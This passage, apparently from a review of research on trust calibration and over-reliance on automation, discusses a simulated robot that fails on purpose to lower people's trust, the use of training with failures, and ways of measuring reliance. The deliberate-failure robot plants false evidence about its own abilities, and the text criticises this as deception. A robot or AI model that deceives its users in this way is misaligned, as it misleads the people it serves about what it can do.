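The robot failed on purpose only in simulation, with no real people. The journal version, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), reports that this robot scored an average of −1.33 across 10,000 runs, compared with −1.67 for a robot that tried to maximize trust. The difference is small, a tenth of a standard deviation.

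One objection is that the robot manipulates the person by creating false evidence. Someone who sees it drop three bottles will conclude that it's clumsy with bottles, which it isn't. Their trust is then better calibrated for the glass but worse for everything else. The method also depends on people not suspecting deception, and Chen and colleagues assume they don't. If people learned that some failures were deliberate, they might dismiss a real failure as another trick.

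The researchers reply that telling people about a limitation may not work. Tesla has told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel when using Autopilot, but a driver whose car has performed well for thousands of miles may ignore the warning. The researchers also argue that a robot dropping a sealed bottle gives people a harmless experience that protects them from a harmful one, such as a broken glass.

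The reply would be stronger if the researchers had compared deliberate failure with a clear request. Their arm could not speak, but it could presumably have had a light that meant "please take this one". If the person moved the glass and the robot moved everything else, they would score 2.9 points, or 0.9 if the person also insisted on taking the can. Even in the second case, a request would beat the simulated score of −1.33 as long as more than about 71% of people complied. A request would also leave people with a true belief about what the robot can do.

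Designers could keep some of the benefit without deceiving operators by telling them beforehand that the system will sometimes stage a failure, but not when. These drills would probably keep operators alert, although they would lower trust less than failures operators believed were real.

Giving people a less reliable system also makes them more careful. In *"Good Enough" Agents*, Rodriguez (2023) ran two experiments on recommendation systems, with 526 and 529 participants. Explanations and more control over the system could lead to overtrust, but lower reliability reduced this effect, apparently because people used their own judgement more.

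But a less reliable aid gives operators many more errors to catch. Suppose an aid makes 10 errors in 100 cases and a complacent operator catches only one, leaving 9. If the designer replaces it with an aid that makes 30 errors, the operator has to catch more than 21 of them to do better. Adding a few staged errors to the better aid's output should keep people checking while leaving them fewer real errors to catch.

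### Practising with failures

Training can let people experience automation failures without danger or deception. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process. The researchers exposed some participants to rare failures of the aid during training, and this group later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, although many still did not check everything they should have. Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least.

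The later life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since students who had seen the aid fail early accepted fewer wrong diagnoses at the end. Both experiments used the same kind of task and lasted hours, so neither can show whether a failure in training still has an effect months later.

Telling people about a system's limits can also help. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a driving study by Khastgir and colleagues in which people who learned what an automated car could and couldn't do trusted it more, whether its capability was high or low, and had fewer accidents with the low-capability car. Higher trust and safer use can go together if people know what they can trust the system to do.

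Training has to teach operators separately how often a system fails and what its failures look like. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses. To give trainees practice with failures, an instructor might include one in 20 exercises. A trainee who judged the failure rate by counting would expect the system to fail 5% of the time, which is 50 times too often, and might waste effort on checks or refuse to use it. The instructor can avoid this by stating the real rate and explaining that the exercises contain extra failures.

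It also matters which failures trainees see. A trainee who has seen an aid name the wrong valve will probably look out for wrong valves, but may not notice when the aid fails to report a leak. The designers of a new system may not know all the ways it can fail. They could start with failures found in testing and add exercises as operators report others, particularly after an update.

### How to test a design

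To find out whether a design improves reliance, researchers need to record separately what operators do with correct and incorrect advice. Suppose two operators each judge 100 cases that each have two possible answers, using an aid that is right in 80 of them. The table shows what they do.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed, out of 80 | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 14 | 5 |
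| Total recommendations followed | 90 | 75 |
| Correct final answers | 82 | 85 |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 25% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 12.5% |

With only two possible answers, an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation must be right. Operator B therefore has more correct answers (70 + 15 = 85) than operator A (76 + 6 = 82), but a researcher who looked only at agreement with the aid would think that A made better use of it.

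The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that an operator follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. Both need to be low, because an operator who follows every recommendation has an under-reliance rate of 0% but an over-reliance rate of 100%, and one who rejects every recommendation has the reverse.

These rates also show how well operators distinguish good advice from bad. Someone who followed a random 90 of the 100 recommendations would be right in 74 cases on average, so A's judgement adds 8 correct answers. Someone who followed a random 75 would be right in 65 on average, so B's judgement adds 20. A design that only made operators more cautious would lower agreement without increasing this gain.

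A can be the better operator in some jobs, because one kind of error may do more harm than the other. A follows 9 more wrong recommendations than B but rejects 6 fewer correct ones. If rejecting a correct recommendation does more than 1.5 times as much harm as following a wrong one, A's errors do less harm overall.

Agreement can also overstate how much an operator relies on the aid. If A would have been right without help in 60 of the 76 cases where they followed correct advice, the aid improved at most 16 answers. Researchers can measure this by asking operators for an answer before showing them the advice, as Yang and colleagues did in their memory task. However, answering first may make people think harder and so rely on the aid less than they would in normal use.

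Wrong recommendations are usually rare, which makes over-reliance hard to measure precisely. Even with 20 wrong recommendations, A's true over-reliance rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, and B's from 9% to 49%. If an aid were wrong once in 1,000 cases, a researcher would need about 20,000 cases to observe 20 errors. Adding known errors to a test is much quicker, but operators may become more careful if they notice errors are unusually common.

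Most of the research has used less direct measures. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most often compared average trust in a more reliable system with average trust in a less reliable one, and took a difference as a sign of calibration. Others correlated trust with reliability. As with Yu and colleagues' glass inspectors, such results can show that people tell systems apart, but not that their trust is calibrated. If someone rates their trust in systems of 90%, 70% and 50% reliability at 95, 90 and 85, the correlation is perfect, but if those ratings are percentages, the person overtrusts the least reliable system by 35 points.

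Only 18 of the 96 papers compared people's behaviour with the best possible behaviour. Jensen and colleagues, for example, let people check images for dangerous vehicles themselves or leave them to an automated aid, and calculated how many images people should leave to the aid in each condition. Even this method measures how much people rely on automation rather than how much they trust it.

In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) propose measuring trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales. In their planned experiment, people sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to a robot that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. The belt runs at a speed that lets each person sort 80% alone.

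The right amount of reliance depends on the operator's ability as well as the system's. If the robot can keep up with half of the pieces and the person with 80%, together they can sort everything as long as the robot gets between 20% and 50%. A person who gives it 30% loses no points by handing over less than the robot can handle, so reliance can be calibrated even when the share handed over doesn't equal the robot's capability.

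None of the 96 papers tested a design in the field. Most online studies recruited participants through crowdsourcing panels, and many laboratory studies used students. A display that helps students for an hour may not help a controller who is in their fifth year of using it and may have stopped looking at it.

Designers of some AI systems will also have a legal reason to consider over-reliance. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. High-risk systems include some AI used in hiring and in medical devices. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed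 the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Operators can know about automation bias and still not resist it. Operator A could explain the term and still follow 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations, so a provider that tests only what operators know could miss the problem that Article 14 describes.
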